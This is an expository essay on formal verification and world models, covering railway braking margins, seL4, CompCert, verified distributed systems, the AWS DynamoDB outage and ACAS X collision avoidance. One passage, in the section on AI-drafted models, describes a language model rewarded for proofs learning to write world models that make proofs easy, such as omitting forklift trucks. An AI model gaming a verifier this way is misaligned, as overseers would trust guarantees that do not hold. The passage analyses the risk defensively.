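People can generalise from tests only if they have a theory of how the system works. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, illustrates this with a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests shows that the program is right in those 120 cases but gives no particular reason to trust its next answer. People trust an ordinary calculator because a short theory explains why it works for all numbers, and the tests support the theory.

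The braking equation is a short theory in this sense. If it correctly predicts stops from 20 and 40 m/s, it is reasonable to rely on it at 30 m/s. But the tests support it only for the kinds of rail the testers used.

Worden also argues that testing can never justify confidence in a large neural network, because nobody can have a workable theory of one. That is a fair worry about the largest networks, but his claim that there is no way to prove a general property of a neural network is too strong. Researchers have proved bounds on the outputs of some small networks over whole ranges of inputs.

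### How wide to make the ranges

Engineers can sometimes use physics to find a bad range before running a test. If μ is the coefficient of friction between wheel and rail, a train on level track cannot brake harder than μ·g, where g is 9.8 m/s². A minimum braking rate of 0.7 m/s² therefore assumes that μ never falls below about 0.07. RAIB reproduces an industry table that gives 0.05 to 0.10 for typical autumn mornings, so the original range leaves out some of them.

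It is less clear where the new range should end. RAIB estimated an average friction of 0.04 to 0.05 for the Salisbury train. When researchers from the University of Sheffield measured wet rail along the same stretch, they found values from 0.02 to 0.20. Industry guidance mentions 0.015 for damp leaf layers, which would limit braking to about 0.15 m/s². Each extension of the range has a price:

| Weakest braking in the model | Distance to stop from 40 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 1,223 m |
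|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s² | 1,223 m | 40 m/s |
| 0.3 m/s² | 2,747 m | 26.4 m/s |
| 0.15 m/s² | 5,413 m | 18.8 m/s |

The bottom row covers the worst rail conditions in the guidance. But a railway that followed it all year would have to run its trains at less than half speed or give drivers more than 5 kilometres' warning. Some passengers would then travel by car instead, which is more dangerous. The top row allows a useful service but is unsound every autumn.

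People also adapt to wide margins. At Salisbury, the first warning signal stood 3,120 metres before the red one, about 190% of the minimum braking distance, compared with the 110% to 150% recommended by the industry standard. In theory, a train could stop in that distance even at 0.27 m/s². The margin only helped if drivers braked promptly, but a driver who braked fully at the first warning on a normal day would stop far too early, so drivers learned to wait and judge the moment for themselves.

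Dividing the operating conditions is often better than choosing one range for all of them. The railway could use 0.7 m/s² on clean rails and 0.3 m/s², with a lower speed limit, where leaves are likely. This keeps most of the benefit of the narrow range, but somebody has to know which rule applies on a given day. On the day of the accident, forecasters had predicted poor grip and several drivers had noticed their wheels sliding, but none of the drivers had reported it to the signaller. RAIB's *Recommendation Status Report* (2026) shows that in February 2026 Network Rail had still only proposed an action plan in response to a recommendation on managing low grip.

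Engineers can also change the train so that the narrow range holds. The Salisbury train dropped sand at a fixed rate in front of one pair of wheels. Newer equipment drops sand at two places and releases more at high speed. RAIB estimated that the newer equipment would probably have prevented the collision. A modeller who cannot justify a bound may therefore make more progress by talking to the brake designers than by refining the statistics.

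Narrowing a range to make a failed proof succeed is legitimate only if new evidence about the real system supports the narrower range, or a new rule keeps the system inside it. Otherwise the modeller has assumed the conclusion. A reader can check for this by asking when the modellers fixed each range, and on what evidence.

### Models written by hand

People usually write models like the braking one by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues think this probably gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions and of where it applies, and they point to controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars as examples. An outsider can read the braking model in a minute and ask where the 0.7 came from.

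People who write a model by hand typically err by leaving out what they have not thought of, or what they think belongs to another department. They also tend to trust numbers that have been in use for years. Writing models by hand is slow, so Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that it can produce sufficiently accurate models of very complex systems such as the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem.

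### Models learned from data

The leaves at Salisbury show why learning from data can be useful. Newton's laws give the stopping distance once the friction is known, but according to RAIB the relationship between the weather, the trees and the build-up of crushed leaves "remains largely undefined". A program trained on years of data from trains and weather stations might detect that braking gets worse on a certain bend on damp October evenings, even without a theory of how the leaves build up.

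A learned model has its own typical errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on such models, notes that small errors can build up as a model predicts one step after another. It also warns that a model may lose information that matters for safety if its task doesn't require it. For example, a model that learns to predict train arrival times can do well by assuming average braking, because very slippery rails are rare, so it may never learn to represent them.

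They also distinguish simulators built from physics from those learned from data. A physics-based simulator can come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its training data and on how well it generalises beyond them. The learned simulator's assumptions are harder to check because nobody has written them down as equations.

Researchers have tried to deal with this by measuring the *abstraction error*, the gap between a simplified learned model and the real system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes measures that bound how far the model's transition probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose that in every state the model's probability for any set of next states is within δ of the true probability. These errors can add up, so over n steps the true probability of an accident can exceed the model's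 by at most n·δ. If δ is 0.0001 and a journey takes 100 steps, a predicted accident risk of 0.5% means a true risk of at most 1.5%. This guarantee requires the error to be within δ in *every* state the system can visit, but measurements often give only an average over the data.

The difference matters a great deal once an AI system uses the model for planning. The same paper gives the example of a delivery robot that has learned its way around a warehouse mostly by using the main corridor. It then finds a shortcut it has rarely visited, which the model predicts is safe because the data contain no forklift trucks there. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shortcut accounts for one in 10,000 recorded steps. Even if the model were completely wrong about the shortcut, this would add at most 0.0001 to the average error, but the robot now takes the shortcut on every trip because it is faster.

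A planner selects actions with good predicted results, and some of those predictions are good only because the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A model may therefore pass a conformance test on a random sample of old journeys and fail on the journeys that the planner chooses.

*Foundation World Models* notes that current estimates of abstraction error have this weakness. They are conservative, and they often assume that the data do not change or that the agent has already explored everything. The paper proposes continually updating the estimates as the agent gathers experience, and treating the shortcut as uncertified in the meantime. That seems the right rule, though the robot will have to avoid some good shortcuts until somebody has checked them.

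### Models drafted by AI for people to check

A third approach is to have a language model write a program that describes the system, and then have people check it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that these programs will be readable, because language models have learned from code that people wrote. They also hope that the method will scale, because AI does most of the work. They expect the main difficulty to be making the programs' predictions accurate. They also suggest that people can test a learned collection of candidate models by checking whether it gives enough weight to models already in the scientific literature. In the railway case, an auditor could check whether any candidate allows for braking as weak as RAIB found.

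An AI-drafted model is most dangerous when it looks finished. Many reviewers would accept a draft that gave the braking range as 0.7 to 1.1 m/s², with neat comments and correct units, even if it left out the effect of leaves on braking. A missing line is harder to notice than a mistake in an existing one, and reviewers who learned the subject from the same textbooks the AI system used may miss the same things.

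*Foundation World Models* adds an automatic check. A language model writes a program in a formal language, a verifier looks for violations of the specification, and the language model revises the program in response. The agent then experiments in the real environment, and the cycle repeats. The paper also suggests rewarding the language model for successful verifications during training.

A language model rewarded for proofs may learn to write world models that make proofs easy, for example by leaving the forklift trucks out of a warehouse. The verifier would not detect this, because it only compares the program with the specification. To prevent it, the reward should also depend on conformance tests that use measurements the language model has not seen and include journeys the planner would choose.

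Before auditors read the draft, they should go through accident reports for similar systems and list what went wrong, such as fallen leaves on the track for a British railway. They should then look for each item in the model.

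## Verifying software and hardware

A model of software or hardware can be nearly identical to the system it describes, because people designed the rules by which computers run programs and wrote them down. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, whereas railway engineers have to measure how slippery wet leaves are. The processor's circuits treat any voltage near the upper level as a 1, so small physical variations vanish at every step instead of building up. A program is also already a formal text, which a verifier can read directly.

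This is not quite true, partly because people left gaps in the rules. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of behaviour that the standard for the programming language C leaves undefined, and 52 more where it allows a choice. One of the 191 is adding 1 to the largest number a signed integer can hold. Some compilers, the programs that translate C into machine instructions, treat x + 1 > x as always true, yet compute the largest integer plus 1 as the most negative integer. A sound model of C has to allow every permitted choice, and a proof has to show that the program never does anything undefined.

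Circuits suit the method for the same reason. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 10²² years. An engineer can instead represent each wire as a true-or-false variable and use a program called a SAT solver to check whether any input makes the output differ from the correct sum. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that, on the same 2011 computer, the best SAT solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, while the best from 2011 took 40 seconds.

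### One proof, from specification to machine check

Suppose a program receives n readings from a water gauge, called a[0] to a[n − 1], and has to return the highest:

```
m = a[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:  m = a[i]
    i = i + 1
return m
```

If there is at least one reading, the specification requires the returned value m to be one of the readings and no lower than any of them.

The loop can run any number of times, so the proof needs a statement that is true before every pass. This *loop invariant* does the same job as the inductive invariant for the water tank. Here it is:

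*i lies between 1 and n, and m is the highest of the first i readings.*

Before the first pass, i is 1 and m is the first reading, so the invariant holds. Each pass compares one more reading with m, raises m to that reading if it is higher, and adds 1 to i, so the invariant still holds afterwards. The loop stops when i is no longer below n. Since i can't exceed n, it must then equal n, so m is the highest of all n readings, as the specification requires. The loop always stops, because n − i falls by 1 in every pass.

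A verifier turns each of these steps into a formula and uses a solver to search for a counterexample. This program has none. If the programmer had typed i ≤ n by mistake, the solver would have found the case where i equals n and the program reads a[n], just past the end of the list. Heartbleed, a 2014 vulnerability in a widely used encryption library, let attackers steal secret keys. Fisher and colleagues trace it to a missing bounds check.

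### A kernel and a compiler

Finding an invariant is easy for six lines of code and very hard for an operating system kernel such as seL4. The kernel has full control of the machine, divides memory and processor time among programs and determines which of them may communicate. In the seL4 proof, a "sorry" marks a step assumed but not yet proved. According to the seL4 website, the developers removed the last one on 29 July 2009.

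The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the machine. People wrote the proof's 200,000 lines by hand, and a computer checked them. The proof established *functional correctness*, meaning the code behaves as its specification prescribes. This rules out crashes from whole classes of programming error, including the out-of-bounds reading described above.

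The team then closed some of the gaps. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the machine code correctly implements the C code, so the guarantee no longer depends on the compiler. They also describe a proof that the kernel enforces its access rules. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* lists later proofs about system start-up and other processor types.

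Fisher and colleagues put the kernel at about 10,000 lines of C and the proof at about 480,000, or 48 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and the team spent another nine on research and tools. The verified kernel was still practical, taking 227 processor cycles to send a message between programs, compared with 206 in an unverified kernel of the same family.

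CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took only three person-years, and its code and proof together come to 42,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why it took less work than a kernel like seL4. First, a kernel needs a long specification, but a compiler's fits in a sentence, which is that the machine code must behave as the C program does. Second, CompCert works in more than ten separate passes, and its developer could prove each one correct independently, whereas the parts of a kernel depend on each other.

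### Looking for faults in a verified compiler

Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for bugs in compilers, including CompCert. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour, so that each program has only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs, so they didn't need to know the correct result in advance. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually identified it.

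Researchers testing C compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another. In CompCert, a formally verified compiler, they found six bugs that produced wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that reads the C program, which the proof did not cover at the time. One made the compiler treat a comparison with −1 as if negative numbers did not exist.

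Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the processor. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for it, enough for −32,768 to 32,767. The model did not include this limit because CompCert's developers expected the next program in the chain to catch such numbers, which it did.

Every other compiler also had bugs in the middle part, which rearranges programs to make them faster, but Yang and colleagues found none there in CompCert. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. Tests using about six years of processor time then found no wrong-code errors in the new version. Csmith did not generate programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so this is evidence only about the rest of the language, but it is strong evidence because the same tests found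 faults in every other compiler.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A *distributed system* runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent even when machines fail and networks lose messages, which programmers find very hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, compared the systems with one another, and ran them on simulated networks and disks that duplicated messages and failed halfway through writing a file. After more than eight months, they had found 16 bugs.

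| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible software libraries, IronFleet's tools could pass an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
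| The protocols by which the computers agree | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. Many of the 11 came from false assumptions about the environment the software runs in. For example, Verdi's developers assumed that reading from a network connection always returns a whole request, but it may return only the first part. The connecting layer in such systems is usually a few hundred lines long, so a careful team can test it thoroughly. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in its connecting layer.

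One crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory while listing the requests the first had missed. The proof covered the results the code computed but not the memory it needed, so a function proved correct could still crash the server.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. Still, finding no protocol bugs in them is impressive, because Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for such bugs and found that even mature unverified systems have many. It therefore makes sense for a buyer to spend the testing budget on the parts of a system that the proof does not cover.

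### Attacking a quadcopter and a helicopter

ARIA cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in support of its cybersecurity work. HACMS had a red team of professional attackers try to break into its systems. The team received the source code and design documents and had six weeks for each attempt. But it could attack only remotely, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

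At the start, the red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took control. Researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the software could not misuse memory, that it would discard any message without valid credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. They could not guarantee that messages would arrive, because an attacker can jam a radio. The red team failed to break in over the next six weeks.

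This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, so ordinary password protection would also have stopped the first attack.

The second round was a better test of a proved property. The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two compartments. One held the verified critical software, and the other held Linux, a large unverified operating system, with a camera application. Boeing set up its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots, in a similar way. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. It could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight on either aircraft. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight. The attack destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying. On a separate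 flight, the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled with the new software.

The researchers later added a verified *geofence*, a program that overrides the other programs if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. It kept the helicopter inside that area even when a simulated saboteur on the maintenance crew had loaded malicious software.

Compartments also make verification more practical by reducing the amount of code that needs proof. Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying the software that protects everything else, such as kernels and compilers, and leaving the rest unproved. They also advise developing the code and its proof together, so that programmers can choose designs that are easier to prove correct. In 2017, the most powerful tools could handle programs of about 100,000 lines. Infer, which Facebook used to check its mobile apps, ruled out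 only a few kinds of error. It took four hours to analyse all the apps' code but less than ten minutes to check a single change.

### Memory that changes by itself

Proofs about software normally assume that the hardware works correctly, including that each bit in memory keeps its value until a program changes it. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that this was false for many ordinary memory chips, which store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses the same row of memory often enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. In 2015, Google researchers used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to let an ordinary program take control of a Linux machine.

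A verified kernel running on vulnerable memory could be compromised by the same attack. A program confined to its own compartment could alter the kernel's data in the next row of memory without executing a forbidden instruction or having physical access to the machine. People had designed the rule that memory keeps its contents, but they still had to build chips that met it, and this became harder as chips became denser. Engineers can add error correction and other defences, but the software proof can't establish whether these are enough, because that depends on the chip.

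### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing business, has long used formal models of its distributed systems. Its engineers found that testing was inadequate for finding subtle design errors, because one-in-a-million events happen every second in systems as large as theirs. They generally model the design rather than the code. An engineer uses a language such as TLA+ to describe the steps the system can take, and a model checker explores the orders in which those steps can happen.

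Three programs that each take 10 steps can be interleaved in about 5.5 trillion ways, too many to test one by one. Many of these interleavings lead to the same state, so a model checker has far less to do than a tester who tries every interleaving. Counting only how far each program has got, there are 11³, or 1,331, combinations, although the data the programs hold can multiply that number many times.

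On the night of 19 October 2025, customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region could not open new connections to the company's DynamoDB database service for almost three hours. Other services depended on DynamoDB, and the disruption lasted until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses.

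One program regularly produced a new plan for the directory, and three independent copies of another, called Enactors, installed the plans. Before starting, each Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the one already in place. Then this happened:

1. One Enactor passed the check but suffered long delays while installing its plan.
2. A second Enactor installed a much newer plan and started to delete old ones.
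3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use.

DynamoDB's name then resolved to no address. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to fix it by hand.

AWS's written account of the outage does not mention formal models, but Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, discussed them in a conference talk. He said that his team had formal models of many other parts of DynamoDB but none of the part involved in the outage, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript published by Kazuya. The outage was therefore not a failure of a verified system.

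After the outage, Howard's team built a TLA+ model from old design documents and comments in the code, and it showed that the original design was correct. The code had since drifted from the design in small details, which created the fault. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) concludes that a model made at design time would not have caught the race, because the race did not exist yet.

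That is true of a model that engineers make once and never update. If they had updated the model and checked it again after each change, they might well have caught it, but they would have had to recognise each change as important enough to model. seL4 has an advantage here because its proof refers to the code itself, so the proof checker reports any code change that breaks the proof. Checking a separate model of the design would not reveal that the code had changed.

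Howard's team used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare the new model with the code that had been running that night. It found the differences that had led to the race condition, but it also reported deliberate simplifications in the model, so engineers had to judge which differences mattered. The team checked its repair the same way before turning the automation back on.

### What AI has changed, and what it has not

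Outsiders also modelled the race within weeks. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) started from another engineer's model, which its author asked ChatGPT to translate into TLA+. Modelling the fault was much easier than finding it beforehand, since AWS had already published the sequence of events, but the example shows how little work a small formal model now takes.

AI systems have also begun to write the proofs, and a sound checker rejects a bad proof whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes VeriStruct, an AI-based system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data, and Auto-Verus, which learned from its own filtered proofs and reached 3.6 times the proof accuracy of GPT-4o working from a prompt alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current models can do. AI systems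 are clearly getting better at writing proofs, but both results are for small programs and don't show how many of seL4's 11 person-years an AI system would save today.

A checker can't reject a bad specification. In the gauge example, suppose the programmer had required m to be no lower than any reading, but had forgotten to require that it be one of them. A program that always returned the largest possible number would then be provably correct. Lahiri thinks validating specifications is now the central bottleneck, because only the user knows what they wanted.

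He gives a real example in which GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a verifier would pass a program that always returned an empty list. The specification should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

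Lahiri and his colleagues found this fault by testing the specification before there was a program to verify. A good specification should accept correct results and reject wrong ones. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 have the common elements 2 and 3. GPT-4's specification accepts the result 2, 3 and rejects 2, 5 because 5 is not in both lists. But it also accepts 2 alone, which exposes the missing requirement. Across a larger set of specifications, this kind of test found three with the wrong label and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

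Somebody still has to supply the correct results, and even a simple request can have more than one interpretation. For the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, the shared elements could be 2 or 2, 2, depending on whether repeats count. TiCoder, another system that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which its candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small and used short programs, and most users can answer a question about two lists. It is much harder to give examples that specify exactly what a kernel should do, and harder still to do so for a rule written in ordinary language.

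Once a program exists, people can test its specification by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether it then fails verification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the feature that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice. The program still passed verification because the specification did not require that feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew this and did not consider the feature part of what they had promised, although many applications would rely on it. Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool that disables parts of a program one at a time and reruns the verifier. If the proof still succeeds without a part that users need, the specification is missing a requirement.

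## Verifying aircraft, trains and medical devices

Engineers know very accurately how aircraft move, so a proof can cover an aircraft's flight as well as its computer program. A thorough example is the verification of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed a system from the 1970s.

If another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb or descend at a certain rate, or to avoid doing so. It never advises a turn. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This specification, like the one for the self-driving car, involves only positions.

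### Turning the problem round

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table. The designers computed the table from a probabilistic model of encounters, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. For each stored situation, the table holds a score for every piece of advice. ACAS X picks the advice with the best score, interpolating when the actual situation falls between stored ones.

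The table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions, too many for a direct proof about the whole system. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) instead uses the equations of motion to work out a *safe region* for each piece of advice, a set of situations in which following the advice always prevents a near collision. It then checks whether the table gives the advice only in those situations. The safe regions don't depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them when the FAA changes it.

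Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, and the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second) or more. The design assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a rate *a* of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft reaches the advised rate within 3.1 seconds. After t seconds it has climbed at least

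a·t²/2 in the first 3.1 seconds, and 25·t − 25²/(2a) from then on.

It has therefore gained 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. The advice is safe if the aircraft are still more than 500 feet apart horizontally at that moment. The pilot may climb faster, but every permitted flight path lies on or above this one, so checking the slowest climb is enough, just as checking the train with the weakest brakes was enough.

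Pilots need time to react, and the design allows 5 seconds. What the pilot does in those seconds matters a great deal:

| Before following the advice, the pilot | Time to gain 100 feet | Distance needed if the gap closes at 1,500 feet a second |
|---|---|---|
| does not delay | 5.6 s | 8,800 feet |
| flies level for 5 seconds | 10.6 s | 16,300 feet |
| accelerates downwards at half of gravity for 5 seconds | 44.7 s | 67,600 feet |

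The last row is a sound worst case, but a system designed for it would have to raise the alarm when the aircraft were 11 nautical miles apart. Jeannin and colleagues give 7 nautical miles as the upper end for a typical encounter, and they concede that the worst-case manoeuvre may be unrealistic.

The general proof covers any starting heights and speeds. Encounters at an angle need little extra work because only the relative motion matters. If the intruder's path would pass 300 feet to one side, the encounter can be treated as head-on by reducing the radius of the 500-foot circle around the aircraft to √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet.

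The team described each safe region in two ways. One formula refers to every future moment, so it is easy to understand and prove correct but slow to evaluate. The other splits the region into cases that a computer can check quickly. KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about hybrid systems, confirmed that the two are equivalent. Carrying the safety proof over from the first formula to the second originally took more than 200 proof commands. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) reduced that to 16 by proving only that the change was harmless.

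### Comparing the table with the safe regions

The version of ACAS X that Jeannin and colleagues tested stored a table of scores for 648 billion combinations of height, speed, distance, angle and previous advice. Checking them took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The team counted a combination as a *counterexample* if the table's advice failed the test but other advice would have passed.

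Researchers verifying ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, at first required every piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. They found roughly 15 billion counterexamples among about 196 billion combinations in which ACAS X had not yet given any advice. The designers regarded many of these as false alarms because ACAS X often starts with mild advice, such as not to climb, and strengthens it later if necessary. It does this because pilots may stop listening to a system that interrupts them too often.

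The researchers therefore computed larger regions in which advice also passes if later advice can still correct the situation. This left 32 million to 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, which is at most 0.14% of all combinations. Not all of these are dangerous, because the conditions are cautious.

Some of the counterexamples were real problems. In one, the pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet a minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet a minute. If neither aircraft changes its path, they reach the same height while still nearly 2,000 feet apart, and 20 seconds after the start they pass about 560 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is not to climb. If the pilot levels off and ACAS X does not correct the advice, the intruder descends to within about 30 feet of the pilot's aircraft.

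In another case, later advice comes too late. The pilot is descending at 2,000 feet a minute, and the intruder, 300 feet above, is descending at 3,000. The table's advice is to keep descending. The fastest descent ACAS X can advise afterwards is 2,500 feet a minute, still slower than the intruder's. If the first advice had been to climb, the aircraft would have stayed apart.

The ACAS X developers had independently found the first kind of problem by simulation and were already correcting it. Unlike simulation, the proof also identifies situations where the advice is certainly safe within the model.

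### Every assumption in the theorem

The theorem about safe regions holds under these conditions:

1. There are only two aircraft, and nothing else to hit. The equations contain no ground.
2. The aircraft keep the same horizontal speed and direction relative to each other, which in practice means that neither turns.
3. The intruder's rate of climb or descent stays constant.
4. The pilot starts to follow the advice within the stated delay, accelerates at the stated rate or more, and then keeps to the advised climb or descent.
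5. During the delay, the pilot's own vertical acceleration stays within a limit.
6. Where safety depends on later advice, the aircraft also stays within upper limits on its acceleration and rate of climb, and the new advice arrives on time.
7. The encounter starts in a situation for which safe advice exists.
8. ACAS X knows the positions and speeds exactly.

Whether pilots do what the fourth condition requires is a question about people, and mechanics can't settle it.

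The comparison with the table also covered only the stored points, whereas ACAS X usually interpolates between them, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test and not a verification. It covered the core tables but not the other rules in the complete system. The theorem has a complete proof, but nobody has proved that ACAS X always stays within the theorem's conditions.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

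The model's least realistic assumption is that the intruder never changes course, since its pilot is probably trying to avoid a collision too. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game between two pilots. The first pilot chooses an acceleration, and the second then chooses their own, which they may change as often as they like. A proof must show that the first pilot has a strategy that prevents a near collision whatever the second does.

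ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the strategy cannot depend on it. If the intruder can accelerate vertically by at most c, the first pilot accelerates by a + c instead of a. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards at c, the aircraft still separate with a relative acceleration of at least a, so the earlier safe region still applies. For example, if c is one eighth of gravity and a is one quarter, the pilot must accelerate at three eighths of gravity.

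A second version of the game lets the intruder change how fast the horizontal gap closes, up to a maximum, as long as it doesn't turn round and give chase. For this version, Cleaveland and colleagues proved safety only for advice that needs no later correction. For an intruder that manoeuvres vertically, they also proved safety for advice that may need later correction. That proof took 2,782 steps, compared with 163 for the simplest model in which the intruder does not manoeuvre.

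The game removes two unrealistic assumptions, but its theorem gives a weaker guarantee about the pilot's response. The earlier theorem guarantees that every response that complies with the advice is safe, whereas the game theorem guarantees only that a safe response exists, and the pilot has to find it. ACAS X's design assumes an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, which is no longer enough in the example above. The model also includes only relative climb rates, so it cannot rule out a strategy that requires a faster climb than the aircraft can manage.

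### When a neural network replaces the table

The table takes up a lot of memory. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes earlier work that replaced such a table with a neural network, which needed a thousandth of the storage and performed about as well in simulation. But a network's outputs between the tested points are hard to predict, so they need checking.

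Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. In a tiny network whose input x lies between 0 and 2, suppose one neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, x − 1), and the output is the first minus the second. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 2. If outputs below −0.5 are dangerous, this bound is too loose to prove the network safe.

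A verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the input range at 1, where the second neuron switches on. The output is x below 1 and x − (x − 1) = 1 above it, so it stays between 0 and 1 and the proof succeeds. But a network of 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off neurons, which is too many to check one by one. Practical tools use rough bounds to exclude most combinations and split only where they have to.

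In 2017, researchers at Stanford used a tool called Reluplex to prove properties of networks of that size for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. Those proofs covered which outputs a network could give for certain inputs, but not whether two aircraft would collide. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) also modelled the aircraft's motion. Its method bounds the network's advice and then computes every way an encounter could develop. It proved networks safe for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres, as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. When Julian relaxed those limits, the method found potentially unsafe encounters.

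When a verifier follows a flight step by step, its approximations add up. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) avoids this by using the ACAS X theorem, which establishes what advice will stay safe indefinitely in each situation. The verifier then only has to show that the network's advice always meets the theorem's conditions. The check succeeded for *do not climb* and *do not descend* in about 20 minutes each. It found unsafe advice in other cases. In one, the network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more and then to descend at that rate.

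Verifiers now handle much larger networks, but a network's size is a poor guide to what they can prove about it. Since 2022, the benchmarks in the annual competition for these tools have included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For that network, the tools only have to prove that tiny changes to one particular picture do not change the answer. A proof for a collision-avoidance network has to cover every combination of its handful of inputs. A buyer should therefore ask what range of inputs a proof covers before asking how many neurons the network has.

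### An autopilot without the physics

The ACAS X work proves facts about the flight and compares the controller, treated as a table, with those facts. In *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, a NASA team (Brat, Bushnell and colleagues, 2015) instead checked the control software itself, in a simulator of a twin-engine airliner built from about 5,700 blocks in a graphical programming language. The team derived 20 properties to check from 88 requirements.

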